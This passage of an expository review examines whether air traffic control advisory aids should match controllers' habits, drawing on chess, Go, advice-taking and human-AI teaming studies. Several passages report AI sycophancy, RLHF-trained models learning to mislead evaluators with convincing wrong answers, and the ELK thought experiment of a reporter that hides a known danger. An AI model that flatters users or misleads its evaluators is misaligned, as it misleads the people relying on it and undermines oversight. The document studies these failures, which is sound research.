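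The reasons for matching differ less than they appear to in the table, because in both cases the developers used the user's approval as a sign of quality. Strategic conformance is a deliberate design that people can document and reverse, while OpenAI discovered its model's sycophancy after release. But some matching in advisories is also unintended, since a personal model copies its controller's mistakes as a by-product.

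A matching advisory is least like a sycophantic assistant in having a separation check. A program can test a chatbot's code or arithmetic, but most conversations about politics or a quarrel with a friend have no comparable check. The separation check covers only safety, however, and a margin of 10 nm passes as easily as one of 7 nm. The aid can therefore keep agreeing with a controller's inefficient solutions indefinitely, much as a chatbot can keep agreeing with a mistaken user.

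The controller experiments look uncomfortably similar to the chatbot ones on awareness. The MUFASA researchers had to hide the source of the replays for their experiment, but an operational aid that hid its source would invite controllers to treat an echo of their own judgment as a second opinion. Telling them the source would help if they then discounted the agreement, but no trial has tested whether they would.

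Both can also leave other people worse off. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's view. An advisory built from a controller's habits has a similar gap if the controller tends to overlook the extra fuel or the colleague who receives the aircraft.

A matching advisory is most like a sycophantic AI assistant when a controller treats the match as evidence that the solution is good, or when the habit it matches reflects a mistaken belief or makes things worse for somebody else. The comparison fails when several solutions are about equally good and an independent check has ruled out the unsafe ones.

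### Why adapting to a preference isn't sycophancy

An assistant that writes in short sentences for a user who likes them isn't being sycophantic, since users know best what they like to read. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the update, makes the related point that a single default can't suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Batista and Griffiths accept that matching the user is often correct in creative work, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues exclude agreement with genuine preferences from their measure.

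What a user says can also be evidence. If an experienced controller says that a turn is awkward for a certain type of aircraft, an aid may be right to change its proposal. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to separate such reasonable updating from sycophancy by comparing how far a model shifts with how far it should shift under the rules of probability.

A simple test for sycophancy in an air traffic control aid would be to keep the traffic the same and change the user, much as Sharma and colleagues kept the facts fixed and changed what the user said about them. The aid could reasonably suggest different turns to controllers with different habits. But for any given turn, it should give every controller the same predicted CPA, extra distance, and warning about a third aircraft. If those change with the user, the aid is being sycophantic.

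Keeping preferences and facts apart is harder in practice. In tests dated October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement from a particular fictional user. The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9% when they had no information about the user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the intended user raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect.

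The users were synthetic and the messages deliberately provocative, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also no longer their makers' latest. Still, the results show that personal information meant to make an assistant more useful can also make it agree with mistakes, though this isn't inevitable, since some models had near-zero figures.

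The models also agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed least open to disagreement. Without profiles, the average rate was 34.2% for messages that signalled little openness and 14.0% for those that signalled a lot. An air traffic aid that adapted to rejections could likewise end up challenging stubborn controllers least.

The controller who leaves 10 nm between aircraft shows why the distinction is hard to apply. Matching the habit respects a preference if the controller simply finds wide gaps easier to supervise, but it is sycophantic if the controller leaves them because of a belief that forecasts are worse than recorded flights show.

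## Can a system trained to imitate people give better advice than they would?

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce the choices people made in recorded cases. If an air traffic controller leaves 10 nautical miles between aircraft, the records include that margin but not the reason for it, so a model trained on them will advise 10 nautical miles whatever the reason was. To give better advice than the controller, the model needs information that isn't in those records.

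### What imitation optimises

The model takes in a situation, such as a traffic picture, and gives a probability to each possible response. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual response. The penalty is zero if the model treated that response as certain and grows large as the probability approaches zero. The program adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty and goes on to the next case.

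Suppose controllers met the same kind of crossing 100 times, and they turned an aircraft right 60 times, turned it left 30 times and slowed it down 10 times, although turning left was the best solution every time.

| Model's probabilities (right, left, slower) | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 1.11 |
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 3.23 |

The model that nearly always recommends the best solution has by far the highest penalty. The model that recommends each solution as often as the controllers chose it has the lowest possible penalty, because the penalty does not depend on whether a turn was good.

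Chess shows the effect clearly, since computers can judge moves better than people can. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, adapted its neural network to predict what a human would play and called the result Maia. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million online games between players in one band of skill, with ratings from 1100 to 1900. (The average on the website that supplied the games was 1525.)

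Maia predicted 46% to 52% of the players' moves. Versions of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, matched 33% to 41%, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting the moves that were serious mistakes.

The chess program Maia plays like a person because it was trained to predict human moves. Searching ahead through possible continuations usually makes chess programs play better, but it made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Maia also had plenty of data. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 12 million games of self-play are enough to take the chess program Leela from random moves to superhuman strength.

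Maia also imitates some known human biases. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired it with Leela as a team against Stockfish and compared the moves the two recommended. Maia favoured captures and checks, as people do, but it avoided backward moves no more than Leela did.

A model that reproduces mistakes can still be useful if nobody treats its output as advice. *Maia-2* (2024) presents a single model of chess players at many skill levels, intended partly for teaching, where it helps to know what a pupil will probably play. An air traffic aid could similarly use a model of the controller to predict a mistake and warn about it.

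### Getting past human practice

The simplest improvement is to imitate only the best cases. The illustrative controller's margins average 10 nm with a standard deviation of 2 nm, while the best margin would be 7 nm. About 14% of the recorded margins lie between 6 and 8 nm, and a model that imitated only those would advise about 7.2 nm. But, as with Westin's proposal to build aids on best practice, someone must first know what is best. The method also fails if the controller never goes below 9 nm, because the record then has no cases near 7 nm to select.

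Developers can also average over many people, as MAHALO's group model did. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when such a model can outperform everyone it learned from. If the model's choices are an exact blend of everyone's choices, its average score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best person's. It can beat the best person only if it departs from the blend, for instance by always picking the most likely choice.

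Suppose three players each know the best move in one kind of position and pick at random among four moves in the other two kinds. Each player is right half the time. In every kind of position, a model trained to imitate all three gives the best move a probability of 50% and each of the other three about 17%. The model is right half the time if it draws moves according to those probabilities, and every time if it picks the most likely move. Picking the most likely move works like a majority vote that filters out the players' random errors.

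Zhang and colleagues tested this with models that learned chess from the written moves of online games, without being given the rules. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always picked the most likely move. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players make varied mistakes that cancel out, while players near 1500 are more alike. Three models are weak evidence for that explanation, but the stronger players' recorded moves were less diverse in the positions the researchers could compare.

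The improved models were only about as good as an average player on the website. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. The vote also fails when most people make the same mistake. If most controllers leave too much room because their instructors taught them to, the most likely choice will too.

A system trained on outcomes doesn't depend on human choices. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself, using a network to estimate which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and a search to explore the continuations. The results then train the network, so a strange move that wins becomes more likely in future games. In a 100-game match against the chess engine Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and lost none, although some people later disputed the conditions.

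Chess is unusually well suited to this method because the rules are exact, a program can easily play millions of games, and the only goal is to win. In air traffic control, developers have to write the score themselves, as they did for MAHALO's optimised model, and train in a simulator. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, agents trained by trial and error often make tiny, frequent corrections to heading or speed, which would be too much work for pilots. Training doesn't discourage these corrections unless the score penalises them.

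### What experts learned from programs that don't imitate them

Advice based on outcomes helps people only if they can use it, and the largest body of evidence on whether they can comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs appeared over the next year or so. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional players made from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

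Researchers scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo's preferred move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100. Scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17.

Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game. These departures had been coming later as the number of recorded games grew, but they came earlier after the programs appeared. Before then, departures scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, departures improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so departures scored only 0.09 points lower on average.

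Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.60 points per move adds up over those moves to very roughly 18 percentage points in the chance of winning against an opponent who hasn't improved.

Professional Go players could have improved by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had improved too. Play also improved in moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before, and in moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice. These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't establish that the programs caused the improvement, because the whole profession gained access to them at about the same time and there was no comparison group. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether novelty caused the better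 play.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach specific ideas from AlphaZero. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns linked to particular plans and kept those that another program could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games. For each pattern, they chose chess positions in which AlphaZero's move illustrated the idea.

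Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, first tried to solve a set of these puzzles unaided. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and the number of puzzles in each phase.

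| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, though the fourth improved by only one puzzle. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from practice or an easier second set. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty.

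One grandmaster called a plan to push a pawn near White's own king "not natural" but accepted the reasons for it. In the study's final phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that they fell back on familiar strategies. If so, some of the best players in the world chose familiar strategies over better moves they had already thought of.

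In both studies, experts examined the programs' play closely, away from the game. Controllers with seconds to respond to an advisory can't do that, so the results support using unfamiliar solutions in training more than they support showing them on a radar screen.

### Rewarding advice the judge couldn't have given

When no outcome is available, developers often train on people's approval, so the evaluator's limits affect what the system learns. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assistant answers half its questions correctly and an evaluator approves 90% of the correct answers. The assistant can gain approval by answering 10 more questions in every 100 correctly, or by making its wrong answers convincing enough to raise their approval rate by 10 percentage points.

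| Share of wrong answers the evaluator approves | Approval gained from more right answers | Approval gained from more convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 5 points |
| 40% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 2 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 0 points | 5 points |

As the questions get harder for the evaluator, accuracy earns less and persuasion earns just as much as before.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this pattern in practice. They trained language models on approval in the standard way, without intending to make them deceptive, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge the models' answers to difficult reading questions and programming problems. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions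 and 18.3% on the programming problems. More time might have helped the evaluators, but the controllers in MUFASA had only fifteen seconds.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers on learning by trial and error, made a more general argument in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises their case for systems that learn by acting in the world, since human data will eventually run out. They write that an agent trained on human judgement "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human" (quoted by Antonelli (2025), in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience*). AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo might never have played it if it had learned from such experts' ratings.

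But the limit is what evaluators can recognise, which is often more than they could have found themselves. The grandmasters missed most of AlphaZero's ideas on their own, yet saw the merit of several once they could follow its calculations. Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest when evaluators see only the proposal and cannot examine it further.

An aid might compute that its proposal is dangerous and still not report the danger. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions. Its calculations may include that a thief has tampered with the camera, even though the picture will look normal. Developers add a second part, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases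 simple enough for people to label correctly.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has learned into terms people understand. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so training can't distinguish them. In the hard cases, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe. If the people labelling the simple cases make even one mistake, training favors the human simulator, because only it reproduces the mistake.

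An air traffic control aid might forecast that a third aircraft will climb into the path of a turn. If developers trained its explanations on controllers' judgements of whether turns looked safe, it could still learn to call this turn safe because the controller would think it was.

This thought experiment doesn't show how often real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, and fixes are hard to find under that standard. For example, Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by using that state only as a source of random numbers to choose among the things a person might believe.

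### Checking instead of recognising

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by testing the advice with something other than their own impression. In mathematics, an author can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. A mathematician can accept a proof that passes even if it looks bizarre and nobody would have thought of it. The program doesn't check whether the formal statement says what the author meant, or whether the theorem is worth proving.

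A controller could accept an odd-looking turn if software had tested that it keeps aircraft safely separated. A flight path is harder to check than a proof because the test depends on a forecast. Simulating the path with many different winds and pilot delays helps, but it can't rule out rare failures. If the aircraft stay apart in all of 300 random runs, the true failure rate could still be 1%, since a path that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. This estimate also assumes that the simulated winds and delays are realistic.

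The test also does not account for fuel or the next sector, but unlike familiarity, it can catch an unsafe proposal that looks exactly like the controller's usual solution.

### A 2026 agent that tests every plan

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes Mallard, an agent in which Kent, De Ath and colleagues combined familiar solutions with this kind of test. They wanted to avoid the erratic-looking manoeuvres of optimisers, but they did not test their claim that such manoeuvres reduce controllers' trust.

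Mallard works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes, with an extra lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. It starts with the most efficient plan for every aircraft and simulates the next hour. The simulations can vary the wind and the pilots' response times, and include 15 minutes of lost radio contact, during which aircraft keep following their last instruction.

If the simulation shows a conflict, Mallard classifies the earliest one by the aircraft's relative headings, speeds and vertical movement. Each class has a ranked list of strategies drawn up with experts. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, the first option moves each to the lane on its own left or right. This puts them in lanes 7 nm apart, and the navigation standard keeps each aircraft within 1 nm of its lane, so they stay at least 5 nm apart.

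Mallard then simulates the whole sector again, because a change that solves one conflict can cause another. If a new conflict appears, Mallard tries to solve that too, up to three changes deep. If that fails, it goes back and tries the next strategy. It accepts the first plan that keeps all aircraft apart. If it finds none, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller.

Kent and colleagues criticise rule-based agents for assuming that a standard manoeuvre will be safe in a familiar situation. Mallard's strategies are just as conventional, but it discards any that would send an aircraft toward a third one. It would therefore catch the mistake of a controller who always turns behind the crossing aircraft without checking what follows it, as long as the simulator predicted the traffic correctly.

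But Mallard can only propose types of manoeuvre that are in its library, and it may miss a shorter path because it stops at the first safe plan. Kent and colleagues accept both limits in exchange for speed and for plans that controllers can follow. So Mallard may improve on an individual controller by checking more carefully and consistently, but it can't discover a better strategy the way AlphaZero did.

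The results so far are preliminary. Kent and colleagues walked active British controllers and instructors through example conflicts, and the controllers said that Mallard's logic broadly resembled their own reasoning and that its manoeuvres were sound. In early simulator tests on a small subset of training scenarios, Mallard could resolve conflicts without creating new ones. The paper gives no success rates, fuel figures or comparison with human controllers.

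The controllers' approval is mostly evidence that Mallard's solutions are familiar to them, which was likely from the start because experts helped choose its strategies. Kent and colleagues plan to run it through a full set of training scenarios, measure separation, fuel and delay, and compare its solutions with those of controllers handling the same traffic.

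## How far from the user's own habit should advice go?

Controllers might reject advice that went beyond familiar solutions like Mallard's, and a better turn doesn't help the traffic if it is rejected. The average gain from an advisory is the chance that the controller accepts it multiplied by the improvement it brings when accepted. Moving the advice further from the controller's habit usually lowers acceptance, so it increases the average gain only if the improvement grows enough to make up for that.

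### How much better must a different solution be?

MUFASA's controllers accepted 75.0% of their own earlier solutions and 56.6% of a colleague's different ones. Let s be the value of the time a controller saves by accepting an advisory, and c the cost of the time spent on one that the controller rejects. Let b be the extra benefit of the different solution when the controller accepts it, in the same unit, such as seconds of the controller's time. The average value of one advisory is then

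- matching: 0.750 × s − 0.250 × c
- different: 0.566 × (s + b) − 0.434 × c

The different advisory is worth more than the familiar one when 0.566 × b exceeds 0.184 × (s + c), where b is the different solution's extra benefit, s is the benefit of accepting the familiar one, and c is the loss from rejecting either. So b has to exceed about 0.33 × (s + c), or 0.35 × (s + c) with the 76.2% acceptance on TU Delft's page. If accepting saves 20 seconds and rejecting loses 7, both invented figures, the different solution has to save about 9 seconds more than the familiar one.

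That threshold looks low, but MUFASA's different solutions may not have met it. The researchers never scored those solutions, so b could have been zero or negative, and they did not measure s or c in real operations. The 56.6% also describes solutions that happened to differ. Controllers might accept an optimiser's solutions less often if they look stranger, or more often if they look clearly better. Because b is mostly fuel and flight time, while s and c are a controller's attention, comparing them requires a value judgement.

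The calculation also assumes that controllers keep using the aid however often they reject its advice. If each rejection instead carried a 1% chance that the controller would switch the aid off for good, either aid would be rejected about 100 times before being switched off. Controllers accept the matching aid's advice three times per rejection and the different aid's only 1.3 times, so the different aid comes out ahead only if b exceeds 1.3 × s. With s at 20 seconds, the threshold for b rises from 9 seconds to 26. The penalty for a rejection no longer affects the comparison, since both aids are rejected the same number of times.

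### What distance does to the weight of advice

MUFASA compared only two kinds of advice, so it can't show how acceptance changes as advice moves further away. Psychologists have measured this with numerical estimates. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked people for the dates of historical events, showed them somebody else's estimate, and let them revise their own. He defined the weight of the advice as

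weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, is advised that it opened in 1830, and settles on 1885. They have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.27. The average weight in Yaniv's first study was also 0.27, although the advisers were on average about as accurate as the people they advised.

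In two further studies, Yaniv varied the distance between the advice and the participant's own estimate. In one, the advice was real estimates from earlier participants. In the other, a computer generated it by shifting the participant's own estimate. Yaniv also split participants into halves by how accurate their initial estimates were.

| Source of advice and participants' knowledge | Near | Intermediate | Far |
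|---|---|---|---|
| Real estimates (24, 50 and 94 years away on average), more knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real estimates, less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Computer-generated (about 18, 43 and 72 years away), more knowledgeable | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computer-generated, less knowledgeable | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In both studies, the more knowledgeable half of the participants gave distant advice less weight. The less knowledgeable half did not do so with real advice, and had little reason to, because the advice cut their average error by 27%, compared with 6% for the others. Controllers know far more about their traffic than these participants knew about history, so they probably respond to distant advice more like the more knowledgeable half.

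The pattern also does not hold when advice is close to the person's own estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, pointed out that three broad categories of distance would hide what happens at very short distances. In six experiments with 344 people in total, they used advice at many distances, mostly 5% to 150% from the participant's own estimate. Participants estimated distances between capitals, the calories in food, or historical dates.

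The weight of advice was lowest when the advice was very close, rose steeply with distance, and peaked at about 64%. It then declined slightly, but not significantly in the pooled data (p = .125). Ren (2021), in *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking*, also found a curved relationship, whose shape depended on outside cues.

Close advice gets little weight mostly because people often don't change their estimate at all. In the first experiment, participants kept their initial estimate about 80% of the time when the advice was closest to it. But Schultze and colleagues also found that close advice raised participants' confidence more than distant advice did, even though a computer had derived the advice from their own estimates.

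Advice further from a person's own estimate can get less weight and still move that estimate more. In Yaniv's study with real estimates, multiplying weight by distance for the more knowledgeable half of participants gives shifts of roughly 8, 14 and 16 years for near, intermediate and far advice. Schultze and colleagues also found in all six of their experiments that people moved further when the advice was further away.

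A person revising an estimate can move part of the way toward advice, however, while a controller in MUFASA could only accept or reject it. MAHALO's controllers could adjust a heading, and those whose usual margins were further from the advised one tended to adjust it more. Distant advice is less likely to be wasted where partial movement is possible, but exaggerating advice to produce a larger shift could be dangerous. If a controller usually leaves 10 nm and gives advice a weight of 0.3, moving that controller to 7 nm would take advice of 0 nm, which is a collision. A controller who followed that advice fully would be worse off than one who ignored it.

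### The best distance when acceptance falls

When the controller must take or leave an advisory, the best distance depends on how quickly acceptance falls. Suppose acceptance at distance d from the controller's habit is exp(−d/k), so that it drops to 37% at distance k, and that the benefit of accepted advice is g × d. The average gain is

g × d × exp(−d/k)

Moving the advice slightly further from the user's habit increases the benefit at a relative rate of 1/d and reduces acceptance at a relative rate of 1/k. The two effects balance at d = k, so an aid should propose a solution that the controller will reject 63% of the time.

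This holds only if the better solution lies at least that far away. In the earlier example, the controller leaves 10 nm where 7 nm would be best. The benefit is the number of miles the margin moves closer to 7. All the figures are invented.

| Advised margin | Miles closer to 7 nm if accepted | Average gain, k = 2 nm | Average gain, k = 4 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 nm | 1 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 8 nm | 2 | 0.74 | 1.21 |
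| 7 nm | 3 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| 6 nm | 2 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

If k is 2 nm, the aid does best by advising 8 nm, although 7 nm is the better margin. If k is 4 nm, the better margin is within k of the user's habit, so the aid should propose 7 nm.

Including the time saved (s) and the loss from rejections (c) moves the best distance closer to the habit, to k − (s + c)/g. If g, the value of each mile of improvement, equals s + c, the best distance for k = 2 nm falls from 2 nm to 1 nm. If g is half that or less, the aid should match the controller exactly. This is the strongest formal case for matching, because any departure loses more than it gains when the possible gains are small relative to the controller's time.

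When a user's usual plan is unsafe, the best advice is the clearly safe solution closest to that plan. If an air traffic controller's usual turn leads toward a third aircraft, a slightly less dangerous turn helps very little, because nearly all the benefit comes from making the path safe. Once the path is clearly safe, moving the advice further from the controller's habit only makes the controller less likely to accept it.

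All of this depends on the assumed curve, and more on its shape than its height. In MUFASA the curve would start at about 75% rather than 100%, but scaling it down doesn't move its peak. In Schultze and colleagues' data the weight of advice hardly fell beyond moderate distances. If acceptance levelled off in the same way, an aid would lose little by proposing the better solution outright. No experiment has measured the curve for controllers, and k probably differs between margins, turn directions and the choice of which aircraft to move.

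### Advice that people only sometimes follow

So far each advisory has stood alone, but many plans need several instructions, and a controller may follow some and not others. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model this case. A person moves through a series of situations, each choice affects which situation comes next, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. In each situation the person follows the advice with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise does what he or she has always done:

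what happens = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × habit

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show with a small example that following ideal advice only some of the time can be worse than either following it fully or keeping to the habit. The habit leads to a good final state. The ideal plan leads to the same state through an intermediate one that pays a small bonus, but the person normally never visits that intermediate state, and their habit there leads to a bad final state. With future rewards discounted by half at each step, the habit alone is worth 0.50 and the ideal plan 0.55. If the person follows each piece of the ideal advice half the time, the result is worth only 0.275. The advice does harm if the person follows it less than 95% of the time.

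The same could happen in a control room. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a controller's usual solution delays an aircraft by 6 minutes. An ideal plan sends it through a gap in other traffic and delays it by only 4 minutes, but needs a second instruction a few minutes later. If the controller gives the first instruction but falls back on habit for the second, the gap closes and the delay is 14 minutes. A modest shortcut delays the aircraft by 5 minutes and needs no second instruction.

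| Chance that the controller follows each instruction | Average delay, ideal plan advised | Average delay, modest shortcut advised |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 min | 6.0 min |
| 50% | 7.5 min | 5.5 min |
| 80% | 6.0 min | 5.2 min |
| 90% | 5.1 min | 5.1 min |
| 100% | 4.0 min | 5.0 min |

MUFASA's controllers accepted a colleague's solutions 56.6% of the time. At that rate, the ideal plan would produce an average delay of 7.3 minutes, longer than with no advice. The ideal plan is the best advice only when the controller follows it more than 90% of the time.

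Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level between 0 and 1, ideal advice can do worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large amount in some problems. They also show that if the designer knows the user's habit and adherence level, an ordinary planning algorithm can find the best advice, which never does worse than the habit alone. When adherence is uncertain, the designer should plan for the lowest plausible value.

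The loss from ignoring partial adherence depends on the user's habit. In a simulated machine-repair problem, the loss was up to 13.3% of the achievable reward when the user's habit was never to repair, and up to 4.0% when the habit was more sensible. In a simplified medical problem, it was up to 6.5% when the doctor always prescribed a low dose and close to zero when the doctor always prescribed a high one. Designers of an aid therefore need to know what its user does in rare situations, and recordings of normal work contain few of those.

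With a single adherence level and decisions that don't affect each other, partial adherence lowers the benefit of advice but does not change which advice is best. A one-instruction conflict with no effect on later traffic would fit this description. In such a conflict, the reason to depart from the ideal advice is that people follow advice less often when it is further from their habit, as in the previous calculation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also extend their model to adherence that falls with distance from habit, which they consider plausible for drug doses.

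They did not test the model on people, and it treats adherence as fixed, although they accept that trust may change as users gain experience. They cite theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a rational person sees how good a machine is only after acting, and may keep overruling a better machine indefinitely. The same could happen with an aid, because a controller who rejects an advisory never sees how it would have turned out.

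When an aid's advice matches the user's habit, designers cannot tell whether the user followed the advice or would have done the same anyway, which makes adherence hard to estimate. An aid that always matches its user will therefore have high acceptance, but designers will not learn whether the user would follow different advice.

In field studies, rejecting advice hurt performance, though not always because the user was wrong. Merchants in one experiment overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. In Alibaba's warehouses, workers sometimes rejected the recommended box because they could see that soft items would fold into a smaller one, a possibility the software did not consider. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations that workers would probably overrule. Deviations fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%, so moving advice toward the user improved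 both compliance and the work. But some of the gain came from correcting the software, and a controller's rejections may also reveal flaws in the advice.

### When a more accurate aid is a worse partner

An aid can also stop matching its users' habits without anyone intending it. When developers retrain a model, it can become more accurate overall but start making mistakes in cases where users had learned to rely on it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a web game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Online workers labelled objects as defective or not, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also compute the answer themselves, which was always right but earned nothing.

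Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as failing on blue squares. Workers who always accepted its labels broke even on average, while those who had learned the rule perfectly could earn 3.2 cents per object. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update only removed errors, and their teams did better. For others it changed the rule and introduced new errors, and these teams did worse than they would have with the less accurate version.

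The payments explain why. A worker who knows exactly when Marvin fails gains only 0.2 cents per object from the extra accuracy. In the worst case, where all the remaining errors fall on objects for which the worker has learned to trust Marvin, earnings drop from 3.2 cents to 0.2 until the worker notices. Bansal and colleagues designed the game so that nobody could become an expert at the task itself, which isolates the effect of knowing the aid's weaknesses. Controllers, by contrast, could often recognize a bad suggestion by judging the suggestion itself.

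Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Ordinary retraining can produce low compatibility. When they trained simple classifiers to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000, the second was more accurate but kept only 40% of the first one's correct answers. Adding a penalty for new errors improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but larger gains reduced accuracy more.

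Penalising a new model for every departure from the old one makes it copy the old model's mistakes too. Penalising departures only where the old model was right avoids this, but it requires knowing which answers were right, and a record of a controller's solutions doesn't show that.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) extends the argument to a model's initial training. It considers a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the problem alone, and its experiments on real datasets show that the most accurate model may not give the best joint result. In an invented example, one model is right in 90 of 100 cases, with errors nobody can predict. Another is right in only 87, but 12 of its 13 errors fall in 20 recognisable cases. A user who is right 90% of the time gets 90 right with the first model, whether they accept everything or nothing. With the second, the user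 solves those 20 cases, accepts the rest, and gets 97 right.

*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts the compatibility penalty to each user. In one test, this improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 4% to 60% across six "users", which were dataset categories such as "wife" and "own-child" rather than people working with a model. These results come from small classifiers that predate current AI assistants, so they show that accuracy and usefulness can diverge but not how often.

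More recent evidence on this trade-off is indirect. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams that included a supposed AI secretly controlled by a human expert. The all-human teams performed better overall (p = .0001), but not significantly better on easy tasks (p = .44). People may therefore work less well with a partner they believe is software, even when it has an expert's skill. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, by contrast, the same answers had more influence when people attributed them to an AI. How far advice can depart from controllers' habits before they stop accepting it may thus depend on what they think of its source, so an estimate of k from one aid, or from colleagues' suggestions, may not apply to a different aid.

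## Which designs keep acceptance while offering better solutions?

An aid can start with proposals close to the controller's habits and depart from them over time, let the controller partly choose how far its proposals differ from those habits, or withhold its proposal until the controller has decided. Nobody has run a full trial of any of the six designs below with controllers, so the evidence comes from studies of parts of a design or of other kinds of work.

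### Match first, then shift

Westin suspects that matching matters most while an aid is new, because trust and perceived reliability matter more after long use. He proposes an aid that matches the controller's style for a transitional period and then gradually changes to a better style, so that the controller learns from it.

For the controller who leaves 10 nm where 7 nm would be best, the aid might always advise 1 nm less than the current habit. Each proposal would be familiar enough to have a good chance of acceptance. If each accepted advisory closed half a per cent of the gap between habit and advice, the rough rate in Glickman and Sharot's face task, it would take 400 of them to bring the habit down to 8 nm. If the habit didn't change at all, the aid would have to either keep advising 9 nm or advise less and lose acceptance.

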